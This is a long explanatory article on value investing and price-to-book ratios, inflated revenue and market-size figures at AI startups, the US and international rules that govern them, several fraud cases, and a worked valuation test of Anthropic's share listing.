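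The success of a few technology companies explains more. Facebook, Amazon, Netflix, Google, Apple and Microsoft together rose more than tenfold after 2007. None of them was in the cheap group, and by June 2020 they made up 32% of the standard portfolio of large, expensive companies.

Arnott and colleagues then split the strategy's yearly return into three parts:

- **Profits and growth.** Expensive companies usually earn more on their book value and grow faster, which helps the expensive group.
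- **Moves between groups.** A cheap company whose prospects improve might go from one times book value to two, which doubles its shareholders' money. The researcher then replaces it with another cheap company. Expensive companies that disappoint move the other way. Both kinds of move help the cheap group.
- **Relative prices.** Suppose investors start paying six times book value for the expensive group instead of five, though its companies earn no more than before. Expensive shares gain 20% and the strategy loses 20 points.

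The next table gives each part in percentage points a year. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from the others, and small differences are due to rounding.

| | July 1963 to June 2007 | July 2007 to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Profits and growth | −13.2 | about −15.9 |
| Moves between groups | +19.2 | about +17.0 |
| Total without price changes | +5.9 | +1.1 |
| Change in relative prices | +0.2 | −7.2 |
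| Cheap group's advantage | +6.1 | −6.1 |

If relative prices had not changed, cheap shares would still have beaten expensive ones by 1.1 percentage points a year after 2007. Arnott and colleagues conclude that buying cheap shares still worked, and that investors had simply bid up the prices of growth shares. Their evidence only partly supports that conclusion. The strategy's yearly return was 12.2 points lower after 2007 than before, and changing prices account for 7.4 of those points. The other 4.8 points, about two fifths, came from a weaker underlying return. Arnott and colleagues don't consider that underlying return materially different from the earlier one, and thirteen years of noisy data can't show whether the drop is permanent.

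Arnott and colleagues also expected unusually good returns to follow. In June 2020 investors paid nearly twelve times as much per dollar of book value for the expensive group as for the cheap one, when the normal figure was a little under five. Swedroe, in *The Reports of Factor Investing's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, likewise attributes the weak years in the US to the widening price gap rather than disappointing earnings. But a wide gap is a poor signal of when to buy. Slides from Alpha Architect (2023), an investment firm, summarize research finding that extreme gaps are obvious only in hindsight, and that more realistic tests show a weak link with later returns. The study by Arnott and colleagues discloses that Research Affiliates, an investment firm, has a commercial interest in the subject.

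### Adding research back to book value

The decomposition treats book value as a fair yardstick, but companies that spend heavily on research look too expensive because most of that spending is missing from their balance sheets. Researchers try to repair this by treating past spending as an asset that wears out:

closing stock = opening stock − depreciation + new spending

With an opening stock of $10 billion, 20% depreciation and $4 billion of new spending, the closing stock is $10 billion − $2 billion + $4 billion = $12 billion. The researcher adds this stock to book value and usually subtracts goodwill, because goodwill may already include research acquired with another firm.

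For the invented AI lab, adding back its first year of research spending lowers the price-to-book ratio from 19.4 to 10.9.

Deciding which spending to count as an asset is hard. In *Intangible capital and the investment-q relation*, Peters and Taylor (2017) counted all research spending and 30% of other overheads, such as marketing and staff training, for US companies from 1975 to 2011. They tested whether companies invest more when the market values them highly relative to their assets, as economic theory predicts, but didn't test share returns. When the assets included this spending, the ratio of market value to assets explained 21% of the variation in companies' physical investment over time, 28% for intangible investment and 33% for both together. The usual ratio, which leaves out intangible assets, typically explained less. The added assets therefore seem to measure something real, even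 though the 30% is a rough guess.

Eisfeldt, Kim and Papanikolaou (2021), in *Intangible Value*, tested whether adding intangible assets to book value improves its prediction of share returns. They trace the 30% share of overheads to a study of six drug companies' accounts from 2006, so they count all overheads, including research, as assets and write off 20% a year. They also rank each company only against others in its industry, because industries classify costs differently. From 1975 to 2018 their version of the strategy beat the traditional one by 2.11 percentage points a year, and by more after 2007. A small part of the improvement came from ranking within industries rather than from the added assets.

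Other tests also favor the repair:

- Arnott and colleagues, using the 30% rule, found that it added 1.3 points a year from 1963 to 2020 and 2.2 points a year after 2007.
- LeCompte, in *Effects of Capitalizing Intangibles on Factor Models of Stock Returns*, summarizes a study of US shares from 1977 to 2018 in which a measure combining both kinds of book value earned 0.38 points a month, against 0.23 for the traditional one. Neither figure allows for trading costs.
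- A separate research summary from Alpha Architect (2023) covers the US, Europe, Japan and the rest of Asia Pacific from 1983 to 2021, and reports that the repaired measure did better over the whole sample and across all regions.

These studies overlap in companies and years, so they provide less independent support than the same number of separate studies would. Researchers also proposed most of these adjustments after the traditional measure had started to fail, when they knew which companies it had missed. A fairer test would fix the rules now and apply them to future returns. The adjustments also didn't prevent losses. In Arnott and colleagues' version, the worst relative loss up to June 2020 was 43%, compared with 55% for the traditional measure, although the 43% loss had lasted only three and a half years.

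### The case that book value is obsolete

Morningstar's *The Value Stock Comeback Is Messy. Here's Why Investors Shouldn't Turn Away* (2026) describes skeptics who say that the advantage of cheap shares never existed or no longer does, partly because price-to-book ratios miss intangible assets. Arnott and colleagues' own figures support the point about intangible assets. By 2020 the research and overhead assets missing from book value were worth about 20% of recorded book value at cheap companies, but more than 100% at expensive ones. The error is therefore largest among the expensive companies, which the test bets against.

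*The Impact of Intangible Capital on Factor Performance Efficacy* found that book-to-market ratios had become worse at predicting returns only in sectors that rely heavily on intangible assets, according to Interactive Brokers, a brokerage firm. Those sectors clearly include AI development.

Book value also did worse than simpler measures. From January 2007 to June 2020, cheap shares returned 5.4 percentage points a year less than expensive ones when researchers ranked companies by book value relative to price. Adjusting book value halved the gap, and ranking companies by sales relative to price reduced it to 1.0 point. Sales are easier to measure than assets, and a company's accounts record them whether it spends its money on factories or on research. An investor sorting a large group of listed companies by how cheap they are would probably do better to start with sales or profits than with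 unadjusted book value.

Defenders of book value reply that the ratio only has to separate shares with low expectations from shares with high ones, not measure what a company is worth. In 1934 the investors Benjamin Graham and David Dodd wrote that book value had "proved almost worthless as a practical matter" as an estimate of a company's true value, yet ranking companies by it worked for most of the next seventy years. Shares that were cheap on every other measure Arnott and colleagues tried also lost after 2007, so the omission of research from book value can't be the main cause of the weak spell. In *Is (systematic) value investing dead?* (2020), Israel, Laursen and Richardson, who all worked at AQR, a firm that sells value strategies, accept that many such strategies had suffered but argue that it is premature to call them dead.

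Ranking shares by price relative to fundamentals still seems to have some power to predict returns, but book value has become one of the weaker measures to use.

### AI shares and the results since 2022

Cheap shares did much better than growth shares in 2022, when the Russell 1000 Value index of large US companies fell about 8% and the Russell 1000 Growth index fell about 29%. The AI boom then reversed the result. According to Investcentre's *Value is back* (2026), the MSCI World Growth index returned 112% between January 2023 and October 2025, while the MSCI World Value index returned 47%.

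Results for 2025 alone differ by source. *Factor Performance 2025* (2026), by the asset manager Assenagon, reports that value was the strongest strategy that year, with value indexes beating the world market by around 15%. But these indexes hold more European and fewer American shares than the market, and European markets did well. After Assenagon removed the effects of country and industry, the advantage was around 6%. Investment Officer reports that Invesco's value indexes also beat growth in the US and Europe in 2025, despite the excitement about AI.

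The shift continued into 2026. Bloomberg's *Wall Street's Rotation Into Value Has a Dot-Com Warning to It* (2026) reports that the Russell 1000 Value index gained 8.6% in the three months to early February, 14 percentage points more than the growth index, while technology shares slumped. *Beyond AI* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that by June the value index, helped by a surge in energy shares, was up 14% for the year, compared with 5% for the growth index.

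Companies that make chips for AI were part of the reason some value funds did so well, so this was not simply a case of cheap companies beating AI companies. Salisbury's article in Barron's also reports that one fund of cheap US shares, the iShares MSCI USA Value Factor fund, was up 44%, while another, the iShares S&P 500 Value fund, was up 7%. The S&P method, which uses price relative to profits, book value and sales, selects few technology companies. Adam Parker, who runs the research firm Trivariate, said that the huge moves in semiconductor shares "have mattered a lot".

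Trivariate classed 31% of the iShares Russell 1000 Value fund as growth shares, up from 3% in 2004, and the proportion it classed as value had fallen from 52% to 25%. Value funds also rank companies by more than book value, so their returns since 2022 are weak evidence about price-to-book ratios. Three or four years is too short to test a strategy that lost in about three years out of ten even when it worked.

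### What carries over to an AI company

The studies cover groups of hundreds of companies over decades, so an investor can learn very little from them about one share. If cheap shares had an advantage of 5 percentage points a year, and the returns on two individual shares each varied independently by about 50 points from year to year, the cheaper share would beat the more expensive one in only about 53% of years. The advantage becomes noticeable only when an investor holds enough companies for the variations in their individual returns to cancel out.

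A high price-to-book ratio is also a bad reason to reject a particular company. Someone who had avoided every share with a high ratio since 2007 would have missed Amazon and Apple. These shares had low average returns in the early studies because the few great successes did not make up for the many disappointments. An investor who buys one AI company is betting that it will be one of the successes, and its price-to-book ratio does not help predict whether it will be.

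Anthropic is an example of how little the price-to-book ratio adds. After its share sale it had roughly $249 billion in cash, and its market value was $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Ignoring its other assets and its debts, its price-to-book ratio was about 5.2, which would have put it in the most expensive tenth of companies in the 1963–1990 study. Counting research spending as an asset hardly changes this, since even counting all of Anthropic's operating costs for the first nine months of 2026 would lower the ratio only to about 4.6. As with any new listing, the ratio also depends heavily on how much money the share sale raised.

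The risk explanation also fits AI developers badly. In the older data, companies with high prices relative to book value tended to be strong and steadily profitable, which could explain why investors accepted lower returns. Anthropic has operating losses and huge spending commitments, so if its shares do badly, overpricing would be a more natural explanation than low risk.

There is almost no direct evidence on AI developers. Fama and French's 1993 test excluded newly listed companies until they had appeared in the accounting database for two years, and it left companies with negative book value out of the groups entirely. Young AI companies can fail both conditions. French still updates the results. Tuck School of Business' *Description of Fama/French Factors*, which covers data up to July 2026, now requires a company to have a market value for the previous December and for June, and a positive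 book value for the previous year. SpaceX listed in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, so neither can enter the calculation before July 2027, and the first full year of results that includes them will end in June 2028.

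## Why the figures are stretched, and the rules and checks that apply

Accounting rules set how a company calculates book value, and auditors check the result. Founders and their investors decide how to calculate annual recurring revenue (ARR) and total addressable market (TAM), and both gain from high figures.

A higher ARR figure benefits a founder by raising the price of new shares. At 30 times ARR, the claims startup is worth $216 million before new investment if it counts only strict ARR, or $360 million if it adds contracts that haven't started. If it then raises $50 million, the existing owners give up 18.8% of the company at the lower valuation and 12.2% at the higher one.

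Investors also expect faster growth than they used to. TechCrunch quotes Hemant Taneja, who runs the investment firm General Catalyst, as saying in September 2025 that growth from $1 million of ARR to $3 million, $9 million and $27 million was "not interesting". He wanted $1 million, $20 million and $100 million, which is about eleven times the older standard after two years. A founder who can't reach that with signed subscriptions has a strong reason to count other things as ARR.

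The startup's earlier investors gain too. A fund that owns 10% of the claims startup can record its stake at $21.6 million using strict ARR or at $36 million using the looser figure. It receives no cash from the difference, but it can show the higher value to its own backers when it raises its next fund.

Competition among funds makes it harder for investors to insist on a strict definition of ARR. Garfinkle reports that the US had about 700 venture capital firms in the 1990s and has more than 3,000 today. The economist Anton Korinek told Garfinkle that inflated ARR is a symptom of high valuations. In this account, investors with a lot of money to place want a reason to pay more, such as a higher ARR.

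Reporters want record figures because they make a story, and they usually can't see a private company's contracts to check them. Cluely, for example, claimed to have doubled its ARR to $7 million in a week. Chief executive Roy Lee admitted in March 2026 that he had lied to TechCrunch about the $7 million, according to Development Corporate's blog post *AI Startup ARR Manipulation* (2026).

### Whether investors use the figures to pick a winner

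TechCrunch argued in a May 2026 investigation that investors not only tolerate inflated ARR but use it for "kingmaking". When a startup announces a very high figure, the best recruits and the most cautious customers conclude that it has already won its market. They join it or buy from it, which brings in real revenue, while a rival that published an honest figure loses them.

Scott Stevenson, a founder of the legal software company Spellbook, says investors want press coverage that makes the companies they back look like runaway winners. Jack Newton, a founder of Clio, which also makes legal software, says some investors look the other way when their own companies inflate numbers. An unnamed venture capitalist said "investors can't call it out" because everyone has a company presenting contracted ARR as ARR.

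There is good evidence that investors stay silent about stretched figures, because they admit it. The evidence that they do so as part of a deliberate plan is weaker, because an investor who only wanted to avoid embarrassing a portfolio company would behave in much the same way. The effect on an honest rival is the same whatever the motive.

The usual defense of publicized ARR figures is that they mislead few professional investors, because those investors check the accounts. They could do so at the startup whose marketing overstated its ARR by $8 million.

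Investors vary in how much they check, however. Garfinkle reports that they don't necessarily audit the companies they invest in, and that pre-deal checks may include an informal audit but are more often "a game played with trust". Several of the fraud cases below involved professional investors who put in tens of millions of dollars. The defense is reasonable when the founder has only used a loose definition, since a competent investor can uncover that by asking what the number includes, but it's much weaker if the founder has also falsified the records.

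### Who is left exposed

Employees who accept shares in place of salary are probably the most exposed. If the claims startup raises its $50 million at the higher price, it is worth $410 million including the new money, and an engineer who owns 0.1% of it has $410,000 on paper. At the lower price, the company would be worth $266 million and the same stake $266,000.

The difference can grow if the company does badly. Startup investors usually hold preferred shares, which often let them get their money back before anyone else is paid, so the engineer's shares were always worth less than theirs, even at the round's headline price. If the startup later sells for $80 million, the new investors can take their $50 million first. The other shareholders split the remaining $30 million, and the engineer receives about $34,000.

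Customers are also at risk if a startup fails. An insurer that has moved its claims work to the startup, or paid for a year of credits up front, could lose its money and have to switch systems in a hurry.

Small investors may have less information than either group. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) describes a startup that raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people by selling shares under rules that let companies raise money from the general public without a full stock market listing. With an average of about $1,300 invested, none of them would have found it worth paying an accountant to examine the company. Korinek expects the people who made the bets to be the main losers if the boom ends. Employees usually depend on a single company, while venture funds can spread their bets over dozens.

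### What US law requires of each number

Four sets of US rules apply, and they become more demanding as a company moves from private funding to a public listing.

**Fraud law** is the only one of these rules that covers every share sale, including private funding rounds. It forbids a seller to deceive buyers about anything important to their decision, either by making a false statement or by leaving out a fact whose absence makes a true statement misleading. The most common securities fraud charge requires proof that the seller meant to deceive or was reckless. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also use Sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act, which don't require that proof, according to *Enforcement* (2024), a post on a website for corporate lawyers.

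Fraud law clearly covers an ARR figure that a founder gives to someone buying shares. It also covers TAM, but a TAM figure is harder to prove false because it is an estimate. A founder who honestly believes a foolish estimate hasn't lied, but may have been negligent. Fraud law is also harder to apply to a number given only to the press, because prosecutors have no obvious victim if nobody invested because of it.

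In its *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition* (2020), the SEC tells companies to define each performance measure in their filings, show how they calculate it, and explain why it is useful and how managers use it. A company that changes the calculation should consider disclosing what changed, why, and what effect this had, and may need to recalculate earlier figures. Companies should also have internal controls that keep important measures accurate and consistent.

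ARR in a filing falls under the SEC's guidance. The guidance doesn't mention ARR, but its list of examples is explicitly incomplete and includes similar metrics, such as subscriber numbers and average revenue per user. Anthropic's formula for run-rate revenue, with its warnings about holidays and unaudited data, is the kind of disclosure the SEC asks for. TAM mostly falls outside the guidance because it describes a market, not the company's performance.

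The wording is fairly soft, with "should consider" appearing often, and the SEC enforces it partly by sending companies letters. In one letter, reproduced on JD Supra, a site that publishes lawyers' articles, SEC staff asked News Corp to discuss the subscriber and cancellation figures it used on calls with investors, or explain why it didn't need to. The company agreed to add comparisons with earlier periods. A private startup that announces its ARR in a press release never gets such a letter, because it doesn't file reports with the SEC.

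The limits on figures outside accounting rules apply when a listed company adjusts an official financial figure, for example by publishing its profit before training costs. The company must also show the nearest official figure and reconcile the two. WilmerHale's *SEC Provides Guidance on Disclosure of Key Performance Indicators and Metrics* (2020) advises companies to check first whether such rules already cover a measure and, if so, to follow them in full.

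These limits usually don't apply to ARR. The SEC excludes operating and statistical measures, such as the number of subscribers, and companies generally treat the value of active contracts as one of these. A run rate calculated only from recognized revenue is probably excluded too. If the claims startup were listed, it could therefore publish ARR of $7.2 million beside recognized revenue of about $6 million without a table explaining the difference. The limits don't cover TAM either. They would cover a book value with research spending added back, because it adjusts an official figure.

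**Liability for a prospectus** is the strictest kind. People who buy shares issued under a prospectus can sue over an important false or misleading statement in it without proving intent to deceive. The company has very few defenses. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can usually escape liability if they show that they investigated with proper care. If a buyer pays $20 for a share and it falls to $8, damages can reach $12, less any part of the fall that the statement did not cause. This rule covers ARR and TAM figures that appear in the prospectus.

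| US rule | Whom it binds | ARR | TAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud law | Anyone selling shares | Yes | Yes, but harder to prove |
| 2020 guidance | Companies that file with the SEC | Yes | Mostly not |
| Limits on figures outside accounting rules | Listed companies | Usually not | No |
| Prospectus liability | Companies selling shares to the public | Yes, if in the prospectus | Yes, if in the prospectus |

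### A market estimate that cost $30 million

The best example of a company penalized for its market estimate is Zymergen, a biotechnology company that raised about $530 million when it went public in April 2021. It claimed a $1 billion market for its only commercial product, a film for electronic screens. According to Fenwick's *SEC Charges Biotech Co. with Misleading IPO Investors*, the SEC found that the estimate included products for which the film was technically unsuitable and assumed a premium price that Zymergen couldn't support. The finance team had also prepared its forecasts without consulting the sales team, according to BCLP's *SEC penalizes company for "unsupported hype"* (2024).

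Zymergen filed for bankruptcy in 2023 and in 2024 agreed to a $30 million penalty, about 6% of what it had raised, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC brought the case under provisions that do not require proof of intent. Cooley PubCo (2024), a law firm's blog, quotes an SEC official who said that early-stage companies raising public money must have "reasonable estimates of their market potential", and adds that a federal court had allowed investors' own claims to proceed.

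SpaceX's $28.5 trillion market estimate is 28,500 times as large as Zymergen's, but it may be safer legally. SpaceX listed its sources and warned investors not to rely too heavily on the figure. Zymergen's estimate was narrow enough for the SEC to compare with facts the company already knew about its film. A court would find it much harder to identify a false statement in a figure that includes most of the world's digital economy. But the protection Congress gave honest forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings, so SpaceX can rely only on its warnings and its reasoning.

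### Why the new international standard doesn't reach ARR

Companies in Europe and many other places outside the US follow standards from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). From January 2027 these include IFRS 18, which for the first time brings some of the measures managers devise into the audited accounts. A company must put these measures in a single note, explain how it calculates each one, reconcile it with the nearest official figure, and give reasons for any change.

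The rule on management-defined performance measures in the IASB's *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements* (2024) does not cover ARR. It applies only to a "subtotal of income and expenses", and ARR contains no expenses. The standard's guidance says that a measure made up only of income, such as adjusted revenue standing alone, is not such a subtotal. IFRScommunity's *Identification of Management-Defined Performance Measures (MPMs)*, a guide for accountants, also places recurring revenue outside the rule. TAM is excluded because it is not the company's income, and adjusted book value is excluded because the standard separately rules out measures of assets, liabilities and equity.

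The standard also does not cover figures that managers give only in speech or social media posts, where founders often announce their ARR. Disclosure Hub's *Management-defined performance measures* (2026) notes that the IASB considered but rejected a wider definition that would have included, for example, cash flow.

ARR falls outside IFRS 18, but not because it multiplies a month's revenue by 12. In June 2026 the IFRS Interpretations Committee considered a property company that multiplies its last month's rent by 12 and subtracts certain property costs. The IFRS Foundation's *Management-defined Performance Measures* (2026), a staff paper, concluded that such a measure can fall under IFRS 18 even though the company never earned that exact rent during the year. The committee's *Tentative Agenda Decision* (2026) took the same view and invited comments until September.

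If that view stands, a company under these standards could publish a run rate of $15 million without any explanation in its accounts. But if it subtracted $12 million of annualized costs and published an "annualized operating profit" of $3 million, it would have to reconcile that figure with its actual operating profit. The rule is stricter about the profit figure, which is the more informative of the two. Investors can benefit by asking for it, because the reconciliation would come with it.

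### Founders who invented recurring revenue

Manish Lachwani founded HeadSpin, which sold tools for testing mobile apps, and raised more than $100 million between 2017 and 2020 at a valuation that reached about $1.1 billion. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Silicon Valley Start-Up Founder Pleads Guilty To Securities Fraud For Overstating Revenue* describes an ARR spreadsheet that Lachwani controlled and shared with investors. The spreadsheet counted potential customers who hadn't agreed to pay, inflated amounts for real customers, and customers who had left. Lachwani claimed more than $33 million of ARR in 2018 and $54 million in 2019, but the real figures were far lower. He also sent the company's accountant altered invoices.

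HeadSpin's founder went to prison over the company's ARR figure, even though all of its share sales were private. The 2024 sentence was 18 months and a $1 million fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Silicon Valley Start-Up Founder Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*. The maximum was 20 years in prison for each count.

The second case involves SKAEL, an AI company that sold "digital employees", software that automated office work. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2024), its chief executive, Baba Nadimpalli, told investors that ARR was over $2 million at the end of 2020 and $7 million a year later. The SEC's *Baba Nadimpalli* (2024) puts the claimed recurring revenue at more than ten times the true amount, so the true figure behind the $7 million may have been less than $700,000. Nadimpalli raised more than $30 million during that period, and Investment Executive reports that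 he later pleaded guilty to fraud charges.

Other founders faced charges over similar figures:

- **ComplYant**, which sold tax software by subscription, raised over $13 million, mostly from venture capital firms. Bloomberg Law's *Tax Startup CEO Defrauded Venture Capital Firms, SEC Says* (2025) reports that the SEC accused its founder of vastly overstating revenue and subscriber numbers.
- **CaaStle**, a clothing rental business, had overstated its revenue by more than 7,300% in its last false accounts, according to the SEC complaint summarized in FX News Group's *SEC files charges against CaaStle founder in connection with $250M offering fraud*. That would mean reporting about $74 for each real dollar.
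- **Curastory**, an advertising startup, raised $2.8 million from over 1,000 investors. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Startup, Founder Settle SEC Investor Fraud Suit* (2025) reports that its founder agreed to pay a $125,000 penalty.
- **GenesisAI** is the startup with 4,000 small investors. It projected revenue of up to $250 million by 2024 and claimed to be worth more than $200 million, a figure the SEC attributed to its founder's subjective estimates. The founder settled in August 2026, without admitting the allegations, for about $109,000, or 2% of the money raised.

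Several of these companies had already failed when the authorities acted, so investors had a reason to ask where the money went. A startup that invents $5 million of ARR and really has $50 million two years later may never attract an investigation. The list is therefore poor evidence of how common false figures are. The penalties in the smaller cases also don't look high enough to deter a founder who expects real revenue to reach the false figure.

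### Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a British company that promised to make app building easy with AI, collapsed in 2025, the biggest failure among AI startups up to that point. DealStreetAsia's *Potentially bogus sales, revised down revenues triggered Builder.ai collapse* summarizes a Financial Times report that the company cut its 2024 sales figure from $220 million to about $55 million, and its 2023 figure from $180 million to about $45 million. According to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore, lenders who had seen the $220 million projection seized most of the company's cash after learning the lower figure.

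Builder.ai's last funding round valued it at about $1.5 billion, which is about 7 times its original 2024 sales figure but 27 times the corrected one. *Inside the collapse of Microsoft-backed UK tech unicorn Builder.ai* (Heal and Smith, 2025) reported that investors including Qatar were realizing they might have backed a business with largely artificial revenue. Bloomberg's *‘Entrepreneur of the Year’ Brings First Big Bust to the AI Boom* (2025) reports that the founder lost the chief executive's job as investors began to suspect that the company's figures were inflated.

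Builder.ai and the Indian media company VerSe allegedly billed each other. If two companies each send the other a $10 million invoice, both report $10 million of revenue and neither ends up with more cash. In Storyboard18's *Builder.ai accused of faking millions in sales through Dailyhunt-owner VerSe dealings*, VerSe's Umang Bedi said the timing of the payments was unrelated and rejected any suggestion that the companies had not delivered the services. US prosecutors subpoenaed Builder.ai's financial records.

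Builder.ai is stronger evidence than a small fraud would be against the argument that professionals check the figures. Its backers, including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, had invested hundreds of millions of dollars before a financial review found the discrepancy. Comparing reported sales with cash received from customers might have revealed the problem earlier, though it would not detect invoices that two companies actually pay each other.

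### Where a loose definition becomes a false number

Some critics treat the whole practice as fraud. Jeffrey Funk argues in Mind Matters' *AI Startups are Measuring their Revenues in Likely Fraudulent Ways* that multiplying one month's volatile revenue by 12 overstates revenue. This is often true, but the calculation is correct if the month's revenue is real, and a reader who knows the formula can discount the result. Garfinkle argues the opposite, that the most optimistic reading of revenue isn't illegal until someone proves otherwise.

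The test for a number is what the listener would reasonably take it to mean and whether the facts behind it exist. The next table applies this test to the claims startup's pitch to an investor.

| What the startup includes in its "ARR" | Status |
|---|---|
| Best month × 12, with the formula stated | Loose but honest |
| Signed contracts not yet started, with a note | Loose but honest |
| Signed contracts not yet started, without a note | Possibly misleading, depending on what else the investor sees |
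| Third-year prices, without a note | Possibly misleading, especially if customers can leave first |
| A pilot customer who hasn't agreed to pay | False, if presented as a subscription |
| A customer who has left | False |

The last two rows match what Lachwani admitted at HeadSpin. Most of the argument over AI startups is about the third and fourth rows, and the prosecutions described here didn't settle it because they involved much cruder falsehoods. Even so, an accurate label in a footnote may not help a founder who tells investors in a meeting that all the customers are paying.

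Showing investors the correct books gives a founder some protection. An investor who sues for fraud normally has to prove that they relied on the false figure, which is difficult if they also had the correct one. Prosecutors and the SEC don't have to prove reliance, so the protection is weaker against them.

### Voluntary standards

Software investors once shared a fairly settled definition of ARR, though no law enforced it. Anna Barber, a partner at the venture firm M13, told Garfinkle that people no longer know what the terms have to mean.

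Several investors have tried to make revenue reporting clearer, as Bessemer Venture Partners did with its rule for contracted ARR. Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, published an explanation of proper revenue metrics, and Newton credits Stevenson's post with drawing wider attention to it. Intel Capital's *Your AI Revenue is Not Recurrent* uses a separate label, "ERR", for revenue from AI projects that hasn't yet become recurring. This label lets a startup report pilots without calling them subscriptions.

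Few startups seem to follow these rules, since so many still report contracted ARR as ARR. Auditors don't sign off on the figure. Some founders are strict by choice. Ross McNairn of the legal startup Wordsmith told TechCrunch that inflating revenue is short-sighted because it raises a valuation that the company must later justify. Public investors generally judge software companies on ARR, not contracted ARR, so a startup that plans to list will eventually have to report the smaller number.

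But until then, a startup that adopts a strict standard alone looks smaller than its rivals. A voluntary standard would last only if most of the startups in a market, or most of their investors, adopted it together, and investors also gain from the higher figures.

An investor can still hold a company to a definition of ARR by writing it into the share purchase agreement, along with a list of the contracts it includes. If some of those contracts turn out to be unpaid pilots, the investor can claim breach of contract without proving that the founder meant to deceive. The investor can also pay an accountant to recalculate the figure from contracts and bank records. A job candidate can rarely demand either, but can ask for the definition in writing and the strict ARR on the date of the offer.

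## How to test a price with all three numbers

An investor with a sound sales figure, market estimate and balance sheet can test whether the price is reasonable by calculating how much revenue the company would need to justify it. Damodaran did this for Anthropic in August 2026. Gerut (2026) reported that month that the company's backers expected it to go public at $2 trillion or more, over twice its May valuation of $965 billion.

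### From a price to a revenue figure

With a 30% after-tax margin and a 10% cost of capital (another name for the discount rate), Damodaran's deck, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, arrived at close to $1.2 trillion of yearly revenue in ten years, or close to $2 trillion in fifteen. Three steps reproduce both results:

1. **Grow the price.** An investor who wants 10% a year for ten years needs $2 trillion to become $2 trillion × 1.10¹⁰, or about $5.19 trillion.
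2. **Convert it to profit.** By then the company is mature. If it pays out all its profit and grows 3% a year, the steady-growth formula values it at 1 ÷ (10% − 3%), or about 14.3 times profit. It therefore needs a profit of about $363 billion.
3. **Convert profit to revenue.** At a 30% margin, $363 billion of profit takes $1.21 trillion of revenue.

In one line:

revenue needed = price × (1 + cost of capital)^years ÷ (profit multiple × profit margin)

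Over fifteen years, the $2 trillion has to grow to $8.35 trillion, which requires $1.95 trillion in revenue. The 3% growth rate is inferred from Damodaran's answers and closely matches them.

### Comparing the answer with sales

Revenue would have to grow 33% a year for ten years to get from the third quarter's pace of about $68 billion a year to $1.2 trillion. The fifteen-year case needs more revenue but slower growth, about 25% a year. Compared with the base rates, either would be a very long time to keep growing that fast.

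The required growth rate depends heavily on first-year revenue. Cape Fear Advisors had two revenue forecasts for next year, $82 billion and $193 billion. Over the following nine years, revenue would have to grow 35% a year from the lower forecast but only 22% a year from the higher one.

People preparing the share sale looked at nearer dates. A Reuters report on the website of the stock exchange operator Euronext said the valuation depended on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue in 2028. A price of $2 trillion is about 10 times that, which sounds much more modest than the 43 times last disclosed revenue calculated in *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). But after 2028, Anthropic's revenue would still have to grow 25% a year for eight years to reach $1.2 trillion.

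The same Reuters report lists companies being considered as comparisons for Anthropic. Palantir, which sells data software, traded at 53 times expected 2026 revenue, while SpaceX and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare traded at 41.6 times. Comparing Anthropic with them shows whether it is cheaper than other expensive shares, but not whether the whole group is overpriced.

### Comparing the answer with the market claim

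The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would claim a market of $30 trillion, an estimate so large that it makes nearly any price look modest. At the expected price, the company would need revenue equal to only 4% of that market. At $10 trillion, five times the expected price, it would need 20%.

SpaceX's listing in June valued it at $1.77 trillion, so the same formula requires about $1.07 trillion of revenue in ten years. That is just under 4% of the $28.5 trillion market it claims, almost the same share as Anthropic's. But SpaceX had only $18.7 billion of revenue in 2025, so its revenue would have to grow about 50% a year. The comparison with current sales shows that SpaceX has much further to go than Anthropic, which the comparison with market size does not.

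A narrower market estimate is more useful. The $30 trillion falls to between $900 billion and $3 trillion after allowing for how many employers adopt AI and how much of the saving sellers keep. Anthropic would need 40% of a $3 trillion market and more than all of a $900 billion one. So anyone who thinks $2 trillion is a fair price has to believe either that the market will be near the top of that range or that Anthropic will dominate it.

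Anthropic's competitors also need revenue. Damodaran estimates that all AI companies together need $5 trillion, and Anthropic's $1.2 trillion would be nearly a quarter of that.

### Comparing the answer with book value

Suppose growth stopped. What would the recorded assets cover?

Anthropic had roughly $249 billion of cash after its share sale, but that offers limited protection because it has agreed to buy much more than that. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven computing contracts worth $630 billion in the October filing, of which Anthropic can't cancel 70%, or $441 billion. A later filing raised total commitments to about $900.9 billion, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, according to Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*.

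If revenue stayed at October's pace of $81 billion a year, Anthropic would take in about $344 billion between the end of September 2026 and the end of 2030, $107 billion less than the computing bill. Its other costs, such as staff and cloud partners' fees, were about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, excluding the donation charge. At that rate, they would total $97 billion over the same period. Together, the shortfall and these other costs would use up $204 billion of the $249 billion.

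About $45 billion would be left, or $2.50 for each share that buyers paid $83 for. This is a rough and fairly harsh estimate, because a company that had stopped growing would cut costs, cancel what it could and try to rent out spare computing capacity. It would still have $81 billion of yearly sales. Even so, the estimate shows why cash per share is a poor floor for the price of a company with commitments this large.

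### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the $2 trillion price. The growth rates start from $68 billion of revenue.

| Assumption changed | Revenue needed | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| None (30% margin, 10% cost of capital, 10 years) | $1.21 trillion | 33% |
| Margin 15% | $2.42 trillion | 43% |
| Margin 45% | $0.81 trillion | 28% |
| Cost of capital 8% | $0.72 trillion | 27% |
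| Cost of capital 12% | $1.86 trillion | 39% |
| 5 years | $0.75 trillion | 62% |
| 15 years | $1.95 trillion | 25% |

A one-point change in the cost of capital has the biggest effect on the revenue needed. Raising it from 10% to 11% increases that revenue by 25%, because the price has to grow faster and the mature company is also worth less per dollar of profit. Waiting one more year increases it by 10%, and one more point of margin reduces it by only about 3%.

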